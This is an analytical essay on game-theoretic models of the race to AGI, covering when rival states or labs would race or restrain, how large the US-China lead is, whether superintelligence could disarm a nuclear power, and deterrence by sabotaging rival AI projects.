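Safety tests could help leaders decide when to stop, but might also give them an excuse to carry on. In Bostrom's model, a system fails a test with a probability equal to its risk of catastrophe. Such tests are most likely to catch the most dangerous systems, but a system with a 20 percent chance of killing everyone would pass four times out of five.

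## What game theory says about how timelines change incentives

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and ask why developers who would both like to stop might carry on.

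Game theory studies choices like the one between racing and restraint, in which each side's best decision depends on what the other decides. Its models leave out most of politics, but they let researchers change one assumption, such as the date of AGI, while keeping everything else the same.

### Two games and a model of the race

In the prisoner's dilemma, police question two suspects separately, and each can stay silent or betray the other. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both stay silent than if they both betray. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at RAND in 1950.

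A coordination game has more than one stable outcome. Roussel and colleagues give the example of two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Once both are in the same shop, neither gains by leaving alone. Game theorists call an outcome like this a Nash equilibrium.

A promise to slow down is worth little if the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, because each country gains by breaking it. In a coordination game, each country wants to keep its promise as long as it trusts the other to do the same.

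In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) built a model for RAND that can produce either game. Two countries each choose whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or to accelerate and give less attention to risk. Only one country builds AGI, and it receives a benefit, A. The other receives a smaller benefit, B, from adopting the technology later. If either country accelerates, both also lose c, the expected harm from a catastrophe such as a loss of control. If both choose the same pace, they are equally likely to build AGI. If only one accelerates, the slower country builds it with probability x, which is less than half.

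Suppose the rival holds back. A country that also holds back can expect 0.5A + 0.5B, and one that accelerates can expect (1 − x)A + xB − c. It therefore gains from accelerating if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c > 0

The first term is the prize for accelerating, which is the extra chance of coming first multiplied by how much better it is to come first than second. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the prize is larger than the danger, c, and in a coordination game if the danger is larger.

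Abraham and colleagues assign no numbers to these quantities, so these figures are invented for illustration. Let A be 10, B be 2 and x be 0.25, which makes the prize 0.25 × 8 = 2. The table shows what a country can expect when the danger is 1 and when it is 3.

| Own choice | c = 1, rival holds back | c = 1, rival accelerates | c = 3, rival holds back | c = 3, rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
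| Hold back | 6 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Accelerate | 7 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

When the danger is 1, accelerating is better whatever the rival does. When it is 3, the best choice is to match the rival.

If the rival accelerates, a country gains 2 by accelerating too, however large the danger, because in the model both countries face the full danger once either accelerates. The danger restrains a country only to the extent that it expects its rival to hold back. With these numbers, holding back is the better choice if the chance that the rival will hold back is above 2/c, which is 67 percent when c is 3 and 10 percent when c is 20. A country that greatly fears AGI can therefore do better by holding back even if it thinks its rival probably won't.

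A fast takeoff would probably increase both A − B, because the winner could pull further ahead, and c, because there would be less time to correct mistakes. To include the date of AGI, the model has to cover more than one decision.

### Adding the date

In that version, each round ends without AGI with probability p, so a low p means a short timeline. Until AGI arrives, each country earns C per round from its existing AI if both hold back, and a country that accelerates alone earns F. F might be larger than C because better AI brings in more revenue, or smaller because a crash programme costs more than it earns.

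On average, p/(1 − p) rounds pass before the one in which AGI arrives. That is nine rounds if p is 0.9, and one if p is 0.5. If each country sticks to one pace until then, its total payoff is what it expects from AGI plus its interim payoff multiplied by the number of rounds. Mutual restraint is therefore stable when

0.5A + 0.5B + [p/(1 − p)]C > (1 − x)A + xB − c + [p/(1 − p)]F

which rearranges to

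[(1 − p)/p] × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F

The left side is the net temptation from AGI itself, and it counts for more as AGI gets closer. The right side is what restraint earns in the meantime. The same invented values of A, B and x give these results:

| Case | p | Left side | C − F | Is mutual restraint stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize larger (c = 1) | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Prize larger (c = 1) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | No |
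| Danger larger (c = 3) | 0.9 | −0.11 | −0.5 | No |
| Danger larger (c = 3) | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | Yes |

When the prize is larger but restraint pays slightly better in the meantime, a long wait supports restraint, because nine rounds of those better payoffs outweigh the temptation to win. A single round is not enough to outweigh it. When the danger is larger but racing pays better in the meantime, a long wait undermines restraint and a short one supports it. In both cases, the answer changes when p is two-thirds.

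Short timelines thus strengthen whichever is larger, the prize or the danger of AGI itself, so two advisers can both reason soundly from the same forecast and reach opposite conclusions.

Sometimes AGI's arrival date doesn't affect whether restraint is stable. Restraint is never stable if the prize exceeds the danger and racing also brings larger benefits before AGI arrives, and it is always stable if both comparisons are reversed. Since better AI brings in money well before AGI arrives, racing probably has the larger interim benefits for most countries. If so, restraint is possible only for governments that fear AGI more than they want to win it, and only once they think it is near.

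The same logic underlies the plan to move quickly now and slow down near the end, but that plan has a weakness. In the model, mutual racing can still be an equilibrium when the danger is larger and p is 0.5. A country whose rival is racing still gains 2 from AGI by racing too, and it would stop alone only if stopping earned it at least 2 more per round in the meantime. Two governments that had raced for years would not slow down just because restraint had become stable, since they would have to stop together.

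Retaliation can make restraint last longer. Abraham and colleagues also consider a "grim trigger", in which each country holds back until the other accelerates, and then both race until AGI arrives. If the prize is larger and accelerating earns the same interim payoff whether or not the rival joins in, restraint holds at p = 0.5 and breaks down only when p falls below about 0.36. The threat works only if each country can see what the other is doing, and a short timeline leaves fewer rounds to respond.

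Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, also found that the length of the race matters, using a different method. They simulated a population of developers who copy whichever strategies earn the most. Some always follow safety rules, some never do, and some start safely and then copy their opponent's last move. Developers who ignore the rules work s times as fast, but risk a setback that wipes out their winnings.

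In a short race, the final prize is worth far more per round than ordinary sales, so speed matters most. Suppose developers who ignore safety rules move s times as fast as those who follow them. Developers as a group do better by being safe when the chance of a setback is above 1 − 1/s, but safe strategies spread only when it is above 1 − 1/(3s). If ignoring the rules makes developers 50 percent faster, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Between the two thresholds, competition leads to unsafe development that leaves developers worse off, and regulation would help. Above 78 percent, self-interest is enough to make them careful.

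In long races, safe strategies usually win, and Han and colleagues conclude that governments should sometimes encourage more risk-taking. That advice does not apply to catastrophic risks. In their main model, a setback harms only the developer who caused it, and even when they let the harm spread, it reaches only other developers in the race.

### When the rival will not wait

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, objects that Abraham and colleagues describe countries deciding whether to start a race, and instead models the end of one, when a country must deploy its AGI or let its rival deploy first. A catastrophe would harm both countries whoever caused it, so a country would suffer the same harm whether it led or followed, and that harm cancels out when it compares the two options.

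Suppose AGI has an 80 percent chance of being safe, deploying it costs 1, and the follower gets nothing. Leading is better than following if a safe AGI is worth more than 1/0.8 = 1.25, however bad a catastrophe would be. But if a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100, deployment has a positive expected value only if a safe AGI is worth more than (1 + 0.2 × 100)/0.8 = 26.25. Between those two values, each country would rush to deploy a system it expected to do more harm than good. Tan calls this range the "suicide region", and it grows as the potential catastrophe gets worse.

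The danger can even speed up the race if each country thinks its own AI is safer. Suppose each believes that its own system has a 90 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 80 percent, although they cannot both be right. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100, each sees an additional benefit of 10 in deploying first, because it thinks its own system is less likely to cause one. Tan finds this kind of reasoning in public statements by Amodei, Musk and Altman.

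Tan's result holds only if the rival will deploy at that moment whatever happens. The RAND model gives the same result when a country is sure that its rival will accelerate. If the rival might wait, waiting reduces the risk of catastrophe, so the severity of the catastrophe matters again. The two models therefore differ more in how much choice the rival still has than in what counts as rational behaviour. A short timeline makes Tan's assumption more plausible, because a rival already preparing to deploy has less time to change course.

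One of Tan's remedies is to share the benefits. If the follower received 40 percent of them, the value at which leading beats following would rise from 1.25 to 6.25, and with an even split there would be no reason to lead. Aschenbrenner wanted America to offer China a share once America was clearly winning. The offer would slow the race only if China believed in it much earlier.

### How bad a catastrophe must be to stop a race

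Roussel and colleagues calculate how bad a loss of control would have to be for countries to prefer a pause. In their model, a country that races towards superintelligence faces a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins, and pausing carries no such risk. They base the 15 percent on surveys of AI researchers, including an older one in which respondents gave a 31 percent chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. But the survey questions were about AI in general, and nobody has measured how much of the risk a pause would remove.

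A country that "pauses" in the model can still reach superintelligence first, but it gives up speed to do so safely. The model is therefore more a comparison of careful and hasty development than a test of a permanent ban.

The result depends on how bad a catastrophe would be, how far ahead the leader is, how much better it is to win than to lose, and how much luck decides the winner. There are four possible situations, or "worlds". In Preemption, both countries race. In Trust, they could both race or both pause, depending on what each expects the other to do. In Subversion, the leader pauses but the follower races, hoping to overtake it. In Safe Harmony, both pause.

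The following thresholds come from putting sample values into the paper's formulas, assuming that the winner takes the whole prize and luck has little effect on who wins. A catastrophe has a severity of 1 if the gap between losing and catastrophe is as large as the gap between winning and losing.

| Leader's chance of winning if both choose the same policy | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
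|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 75% | Below 2.9 | 2.9 to 3.9 | Never | Above 3.9 |
| 90% | Below 1.0 | Never | 1.0 to 3.7 | Above 3.7 |

When the countries are evenly matched, a race can still happen until a catastrophe is almost nine times as bad as losing. Each has a lot to gain from cutting corners, since racing while the other pauses raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent. A leader with a 90 percent chance of winning has less to gain, and pauses as soon as a catastrophe is worse than losing, while its follower keeps racing until a catastrophe is 3.7 times as bad as losing.

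A small lead can make a pause harder to sustain than no lead at all. If the harm from a catastrophe is set at 2.5, two equal countries could agree to pause, and both would want to keep to the agreement. But if one country's lead gave it a 75 percent chance of winning, the other would race anyway, and the leader would respond by racing too.

A smaller prize makes restraint easier. If the loser kept 30 percent of the value of winning, the upper threshold for two equal countries would fall from 8.9 to 5.9. Roussel and colleagues include in the prize how quickly a win turns into military power, so a fast takeoff raises the thresholds.

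Uncertainty helps even more. Doubling the role of luck lowers the upper threshold to 2.2, because cutting corners then improves the odds of winning much less. The model has no dates, but it suggests one way short timelines could encourage racing. As AGI gets closer, developers may become surer of how to build it and how much they would gain by moving a month faster. But the danger may also become clearer. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes as evidence that fear of losing control has grown since 2023.

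### What rivals know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model suggesting that better information can be dangerous. In the model, several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a given level of capability and chooses how careful to be. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. A team's chance of causing a disaster ranges from zero if it takes every precaution to 100% if it takes none.

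All the teams have the same level of "enmity", which is how much each would mind another's success. At maximum enmity, a team considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster. With two teams at maximum enmity and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent if no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the chance is 67 percent, because a leader who can see a rival close behind skimps on safety to stay ahead. Halving the enmity lowers those figures to zero and 42 percent. With five teams at maximum enmity, they are 80 and 83 percent.

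In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought real developers were almost completely ignorant, because nobody knew how hard AI was or which methods would work. That is much less true in 2026. If the model is right, a race becomes more dangerous as AGI approaches simply because competitors learn where they stand.

This seems to contradict Kreps, who thought openness would calm rivals. Fudenberg and Koh show how both can be right, because the effect of openness depends on what rivals can see. In their model, two companies keep improving a technology that could cause a disaster, and each can stop for good at any time. If each can see immediately when the other stops, neither continues past the point where the risk outweighs the extra profit from getting further ahead of a rival that has stopped. A company that stops at that point knows its rival will see this and stop too.

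If each company learns too slowly that the other has stopped, both may race until disaster strikes. When each thinks its rival may be a fanatic who will never stop, and trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At moderate levels of trust, both might stop immediately or both might race forever. Faster detection can do harm at first, because each company is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Still, knowing that a rival has stopped can end a race, even though knowing its strength can encourage one.

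Even a pause that both sides can check may become harder to maintain over time. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a follower six months behind a paused leader needs 12 months to catch up if it cheats at the start of the pause. Because its computing power keeps growing, it needs only 8.6 months if it cheats after one year and 5.7 months if it cheats after two. The leader has less and less time to notice and respond, even though the visible gap between them has not changed.

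Inspectors can deter cheating without catching every cheat. In Gan's example, each country values cooperation at 2.5, cheating successfully at 3.2 and an open race at 1. A 32 percent chance of detection is enough, because cheating is then worth about 2.5 on average (0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2), no more than cooperating. But as the time to respond shrinks, maintaining that chance requires more intensive monitoring. After about 19 months, monitoring costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it can catch up in 4.4 months, which is too short for the agreement to work even at the start.

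Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so 19 months is not a forecast. In his simulation, a cheat who overtakes the paused leader would still lose the race to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, so cheating is worthwhile only if a temporary lead is useful in itself. More generally, a pause that lets computing power grow becomes more fragile every month, and cheaper monitoring or a faster response would make it last longer.

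### What the models leave out

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same prize, danger and timeline. Real governments may disagree about these, which makes restraint harder. Suppose one country puts p at 0.5 and the other at 0.9. If the prize is larger than the danger, the country that expects AGI soon will race. If the danger is larger and racing brings more benefit than restraint in the meantime, the country that expects a long wait will race. In both cases, its rival has a reason to race too.

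The models also treat each country as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues point out that American presidents face an election every four years, so a policy that is good for the country over decades may be bad for the party in power. A company may also want to race when its government would rather not, because it keeps much of the revenue from moving faster but suffers only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe.

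People may not respond to danger as the models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps instead of one, but increased the risk of a setback if that player won or tied. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent did not significantly change how often players chose the unsafe option, and their attitude to risk made no significant difference either. They were more likely to choose it after their opponent had done so, or when they were falling behind.

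The experiment is a weak guide to how governments would behave in a crisis. Each player risked only their own winnings, and the results about opponents and falling behind came from exploratory analysis after the planned tests found nothing. Still, it is a reason to doubt that warnings about danger will by themselves slow a race while each side can see the other gaining.

For timelines, the most important effect these models leave out is that racing brings AGI forward. In the RAND model, a country that accelerates is more likely to win, but p stays the same. Han and colleagues acknowledge that in their model, too, unsafe behaviour does not change the number of steps to the finish.

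This can reverse the result. In the case where the danger is larger and p is 0.9, with C = 1 and F = 1.5, a country that holds back with its rival can expect 6 + 9 × 1 = 15. One that accelerates alone can expect 5 + 9 × 1.5 = 18.5, so it accelerates. But if accelerating cuts the average wait from nine rounds to four, the country that accelerates alone can expect only 5 + 4 × 1.5 = 11, and holding back is better. The calculation gives no extra value to enjoying AGI's benefits sooner, so an impatient government might still accelerate. But Rendall and colleagues expect a race to leave less time for alignment work, which would make the danger larger than the model assumes.

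A forecast that AGI is near can also be self-fulfilling. If governments care most about winning, believing the forecast makes them race, and racing brings AGI nearer. If they fear the danger more but benefit from racing in the meantime, believing that AGI is far away also makes them race. By the time they think it is close enough to justify restraint, they will already be racing, and no government will want to stop first.

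## Whether a fast takeoff makes a small lead decisive, and how a rival would respond

A country that races hopes to turn a lead of months into lasting power. Whether it can depends on how fast AI is improving at the time and on what rivals do when they notice they are falling behind.

### From months to capability

Suppose some measure of AI capability grows by a factor of g each year, and one country is L years ahead. Its AI is then better by a factor of g^L on that measure. If capability grows fourfold a year, a six-month lead makes the leader's AI 2 times better. If it grows a hundredfold a year, the same lead makes it 10 times better. These rates are only an illustration, because no real measure of capability grows so regularly.

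Even in a fast takeoff, a small lead takes time to grow into a large one. Suppose each country's AI improves fourfold a year until it can take over AI research, and a hundredfold a year after that. If the leader is six months ahead, its AI is twice as good as its rival's when it reaches that point, and about six times as good four months later. The rival reaches the same point six months after the leader, and the gap stops growing at a factor of 10. The rival's time to respond is therefore roughly equal to the leader's head start. A faster takeoff makes the gap larger without giving the rival more time. With ten-thousandfold yearly growth, the gap would reach a factor of 100 in the same six months.

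A rival with fewer chips may improve more slowly even after automating its research, in which case the gap will keep growing. But the gap will shrink if the leader's ideas leak. As Kokotajlo conceded, a lead in time survives a takeoff only if the leader keeps most of its new discoveries secret.

### How far ahead the United States is

Analysts usually measure the American lead by counting the months between an American model first reaching a given score and a Chinese model matching it. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

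Another approach compares open models with closed ones, which developers keep on their own servers. On the same index, Epoch AI found that open models have been four months behind closed ones since January 2026, compared with three months in its earlier estimate. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, and the lag also shows how soon any country with enough chips can match a closed model without stealing it.

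Other tests produce different estimates of the gap. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds a larger gap on the private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb matches each record-setting open model with the earliest closed model that has the same score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combined measure.

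| Comparison | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models behind American ones, since 2023 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 7 months on average |
| Open models behind closed ones, since January 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months on average |
| Open models behind closed ones | Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| Open models behind closed ones | Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
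| Open models behind closed ones | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | About 2 to 3.5 months, after a peak of nearly 10 |

Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private benchmarks are probably a better guide to how models handle unfamiliar work. How well a Chinese model appears to do also depends heavily on which US model it is compared with. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, but beat the stronger Claude Fable 5 on only 12.

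Some estimates measure the lead in performance rather than time. According to Caixin Global (2026), Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. Even a gap this small can represent months of work if scores rise slowly.

How large a capability gap a lead creates also depends on how fast the frontier is advancing. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that pace, a seven-month lead is worth about 8 points, roughly the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If progress became ten times faster, as Chan and colleagues think it could after full automation, the same lead would be worth about 80 points.

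The conversion between months and points is rough. Open models on Epoch's index are four months and 8 points behind the frontier, but at 14 points a year, the frontier would take almost seven months to gain 8 points. The mismatch may be because the frontier sped up in 2026, or because a new closed model often comes out just after an open one has matched the last.

All these figures compare released models, so a laboratory with a much better unreleased model would be further ahead than they indicate. The figures also don't account for how many copies of a model each country has the chips to run.

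### What wears a lead away

Even without copying or stealing, a follower may catch up more easily than the leader can move ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite an argument by Miles Brundage and Grace Werner that extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, so each new step takes more resources than the follower needs to catch up. An intelligence explosion driven by better algorithms might avoid this, at least until new algorithms also became harder to find.

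Imitation helps a rival less in a fast takeoff, because absorbing a published paper or copying a product takes months. With a four-month delay, the follower's AI is worse by a factor of 1.6 if AI improves fourfold a year, and by a factor of 4.6 if it improves a hundredfold. Laboratories would probably also publish less and hold back their best models during a fast takeoff.

Theft is much quicker. A rival that copies a model's weights catches up overnight, at least in the quality of its AI. Even at hundredfold annual growth, a rival that stole a new copy every month would never fall behind by more than a factor of 1.5. It would still need people who could run and improve the stolen model, and enough chips. Oscar Delaney notes in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that a shortage of chips might keep China from competing even with the same models.

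For a leader that wants to keep its advantage through a fast takeoff, stopping spies is therefore more important than stopping imitators. AI could help with this, but it will also help the spies, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think nobody yet knows which side will gain more.

### Whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power

Better AI does not automatically give a country military dominance, especially over a rival with nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons deter an attack as long as enough of them would survive it to strike back. To dominate China or Russia, a country with superintelligence would have to remove the threat of nuclear retaliation.

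In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a fast takeoff might make a small lead decisive. They imagine a "transparent ocean", in which AI analyses so much sensor data that submarines can no longer hide, and missile defences good enough to stop any missiles that survive a first strike.

The political scientist James Fearon disagrees in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues. A country could escape nuclear deterrence only by destroying all its enemy's weapons at once or by building a nearly perfect defence, and he thinks it would probably fail at both even with superintelligence.

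A first strike would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores of weapons at the same time. Suppose the enemy has 200 launchers and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying all of them is only 13 percent. If the chance for each launcher rises to 99.9 percent, the chance of destroying all 200 is 82 percent, which still leaves almost one chance in five of losing a city or more.

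Those figures assume that each shot succeeds or fails independently. But one mistake in the plan could spare dozens of launchers, or one hole in the enemy's command system could let the attacker disable dozens. The attacker would not know which to expect, because nobody can rehearse such a strike in the real world. Fearon argues that no AI could reliably estimate the chances of success for a strike that depends on thousands of uncertain steps.

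The defender can also make the attacker's problem harder. It can multiply decoys, keep bombers in the air and choose their routes at random, so that no amount of intelligence can predict them. If the oceans became transparent, America could put its missile submarines in Lake Superior and Russia its own in Lake Baikal, beyond the reach of an enemy's submarine hunters. If its enemy had a perfect missile shield, a country could smuggle small nuclear devices into the enemy's territory in advance. People already smuggle large quantities of drugs across borders despite great efforts to stop them.

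A cyberattack on an enemy's command systems would need no new hardware, but Fearon thinks it would disable the enemy's weapons only temporarily, so the attacker would have to follow it with a physical attack or overthrow the government. Countries can also isolate their nuclear systems from outside networks more thoroughly than they do now. Fearon has no answer to an AI that could brainwash the officers in charge, but he writes that a country facing one might have several problems more serious than nuclear weapons.

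This last concession is part of a more general point. If people assume that a superintelligence can do anything physics allows, no defence will ever seem good enough, but racing to build one will also make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power. Rendall and colleagues draw a different lesson. They compare people who speculate about how a superintelligence would disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. If Rendall and colleagues are right, Fearon's list of countermeasures is a poor guide to what could go wrong, but so is any list of future superweapons.

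Fearon's argument allows for smaller gains. North Korea has about 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make an invasion too dangerous. Nuclear weapons would do much less to protect territory that a country cares about only a little. Better AI could help a country seize or hold such territory, and Fearon thinks it could help China disable American forces near Taiwan at the start of an attack. An army that could suddenly read and disrupt all its enemy's communications might win a conventional war before the enemy adapted.

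Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage, with which a country is almost certain to get what it wants, from an overwhelming one, with which it can do so while losing almost nothing. America might be able to defeat China and still lose several cities. A leading country whose advantage was decisive but not overwhelming would probably bargain. Even a very large technological gap may not make conquest worthwhile. Mateusz gives the example of North Sentinel, an island whose few inhabitants have driven off visitors with Stone Age weapons. The comparison is weak because no modern state has much reason to conquer the island, but it does show that a much stronger state may have little to gain from conquest.

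### How long weapons and countermeasures take

Takeoff speed matters because both the attacker's weapons and the defender's countermeasures take time. Fearon expects a lag between designing almost any weapon with AI and using it, since people have to build factories, make thousands of small decisions and train with the weapon. Suppose a superintelligence designs a network for tracking submarines, and the leader needs three years to build it. A rival six months behind may understand the design six months later, which would leave it two and a half years to hide its submarines elsewhere. Even if the leader's AI were a hundred times better throughout those years, the leader might not be able to finish the network any sooner.

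The defender can be slow to respond too. Russia developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can cross an ocean, partly because it was worried about American missile defences. In 2002 America withdrew from the treaty limiting those defences, and Russia did not unveil Poseidon until 2018. In a takeoff lasting months, a country would have to rely on measures it could take almost at once, such as dispersing its bombers or disconnecting its computers.

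A fast takeoff therefore favours the leader most in areas that need little new hardware, like hacking. It helps much less with weapons that depend on new factories, unless robots also speed up manufacturing. The time needed to build those factories makes it harder to believe that a lead of a few months would be enough to disarm a nuclear power. Over a longer period, though, an economy with compounding growth could still overtake its rivals, as in the scenarios of gradual domination.

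### Why a shift in power can start a war

Leaders might not find any of this reassuring. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, thinks that leaders' beliefs about AGI will affect the risk of war more than how quickly it arrives or what it can do. A country that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage has the same reason to attack whether or not that expectation is correct.

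Fearon explained the logic in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War is costly, so two states should nearly always be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. One reason they sometimes fail is that a state that is growing stronger may sincerely promise not to exploit its future strength, but nobody can make it keep that promise once it is strong. So its rival may prefer to fight while it still has a chance. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell showed that this can happen whenever power shifts far enough and fast enough, even if both sides know exactly how strong the other is.

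A simple model shows why the speed matters. Let p be the declining state's chance of winning a war today, Δ how much that chance will fall over the next year, and c the harm it would suffer from fighting, as a share of the value of everything in dispute. The state values a benefit next year at δ times the same benefit this year.

Fighting now is worth p − c. If the state waits, it will be able to demand only p − Δ − c next year, because its threat to fight will be weaker. To keep the peace, the rising state has to make up the difference immediately by giving it a share x of this year's benefits, where

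x = (p − c) + δΔ / (1 − δ)

No state can hand over more than there is, so if x is greater than 1, the declining state will do better by fighting.

Suppose the declining state has a 50 percent chance of winning a war now, war would cost it 10 percent of what is at stake, and the annual discount factor, δ, is 0.9. The declining state's chance of winning will eventually fall to 10 percent. If the fall takes ten years, at four percentage points a year, the rising state can keep the peace in the first year by conceding 76 percent of that year's benefits. If the fall takes one year, the rising state would have to concede 400 percent, which is impossible. With these invented numbers, peace breaks down if the fall takes less than six years.

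In this model, nuclear weapons also help prevent war, because a state will not start a war if the damage to it would exceed what it could hope to win, however fast its power is slipping away. With a 50 percent chance of winning, it would never fight if war destroyed more than half of what was at stake. Deterrence could still fail if leaders considered domination by a rival as bad as a nuclear war, or believed that they could use sabotage without starting one.

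### When takeoff is most likely to provoke an attack

A takeoff of intermediate speed is probably the most dangerous. If takeoff lasts decades, power may shift little enough each year for rivals to bargain over the change. A takeoff of a few weeks may be over before anyone outside the laboratory notices. Delaney thinks a takeoff of months to years would give China time to respond and America a chance of a decisive lead. China would also have the strongest reason to act in that case.

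Promises from the leading country would not easily reassure a rival. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, doubt that Russia would be reassured if America said its superintelligence was only for peaceful purposes. Aschenbrenner's proposed offer to China has the same weakness, because America would make its promise just as it became strong enough to break it.

AI might make some promises easier to keep. America could train its systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block any attempt to build a successor without that rule. Delaney raises this possibility but expects America to be reluctant to constrain itself that much. China would also need some way to check that the systems had the rule. Slowing the shift in power may be more dependable, since the rising state would then have less to promise.

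A rival might not attack at all. Rendall and colleagues point out that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, and may find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over activity that looks harmless. But they also note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Taiwan adds to the danger because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and its status is already in dispute.

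China might also prefer to let America reach AGI first. Mueller describes a "fast follower" strategy, in which China would let American companies do the difficult research, steal the results and then put AGI to better use. Under that plan, China would be foolish to destroy the laboratories it was learning from. But the strategy makes sense only while China expects to catch up, so a takeoff that appeared to be leaving it behind would weaken one of its main reasons for patience.

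Mueller notes that a country that had just built AGI might also attack its competitors first to keep its monopoly.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose using the threat of attack to make the rivalry more stable. They expect states to sabotage any rival project that is about to produce superintelligence, and call the resulting deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Each side would refrain from a bid for dominance because it would know that the bid would probably provoke an attack on its own AI projects.

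MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, but it relies on the threat to stop a project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat to punish an attack after it has happened. America has tried to stop Iran from building a nuclear weapon in much the same way. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that it doesn't matter much whether the victim can tell who carried out the sabotage, because the fear of losing the project is enough to deter.

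Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does AI research without human help. A rival could respond first with covert sabotage, then with open cyberattacks, then with physical attacks on data centres, and finally with threats to targets unrelated to AI. Each step would give the other side a chance to back down.

Data centres are good targets for sabotage because they are too big and hot to hide underground easily, and they depend on chips from a fragile supply chain. Hendrycks and Khoja think that protecting them would take enough time and money to slow the project down. Mueller adds that if sabotage is very cheap, a state may try it even when it will probably fail, so moderately good defences may not deter an attack.

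### Whether a rival would notice in time

The main disagreement about MAIM is whether a rival would have enough time to respond. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, argues that a recursion might go too fast for a rival to detect it and act. A rival that waits until AI is already doing its own research has waited until almost the last possible moment. There might be very little time between allowing AI to write software and having it design a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal.

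Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave plenty of time for sabotage. In the earlier example, the leader's advantage grew from a factor of 2 to a factor of 10 over six months. A rival that took two months to notice and another two to act would strike when the factor was about 6. At ten-thousandfold growth, the factor would already be 27 by then. A rival could save time by preparing an attack in advance, as intelligence agencies routinely do. If the recursion lasted only a few weeks, the rival would have time only for an attack it had already prepared.

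Even slow recursive self-improvement may not have a visible beginning. AI already helps researchers, and its share of the work can rise a little with each new model. MIRI compares this to "salami slicing", in which a country takes what it wants in pieces too small to justify a war. A foreign government would also have to judge a model's abilities from the outside, when even the developers cannot predict them, since people often find new abilities after training.

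Inspections would help, but MIRI sees a circular problem. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept inspections, while a government needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The government could avoid this problem by threatening something other than AI, but that would make the confrontation more dangerous.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can work without a precise trigger. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and nobody seems eager to test the limit. Delaney makes a similar point about Russian aircraft near NATO's borders. These examples show that vague threats can deter people from acts they recognise as hostile. They are weaker evidence about AI research, which a company might continue for commercial reasons without thinking it was approaching anyone's limit.

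### Whether sabotage would be enough

MIRI also doubts that sabotage can do more than delay a project. Developers who discover tampering in a training run can go back to an earlier copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably damaged only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the wargames that Abecassis had seen, America and China constantly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both carried on more slowly.

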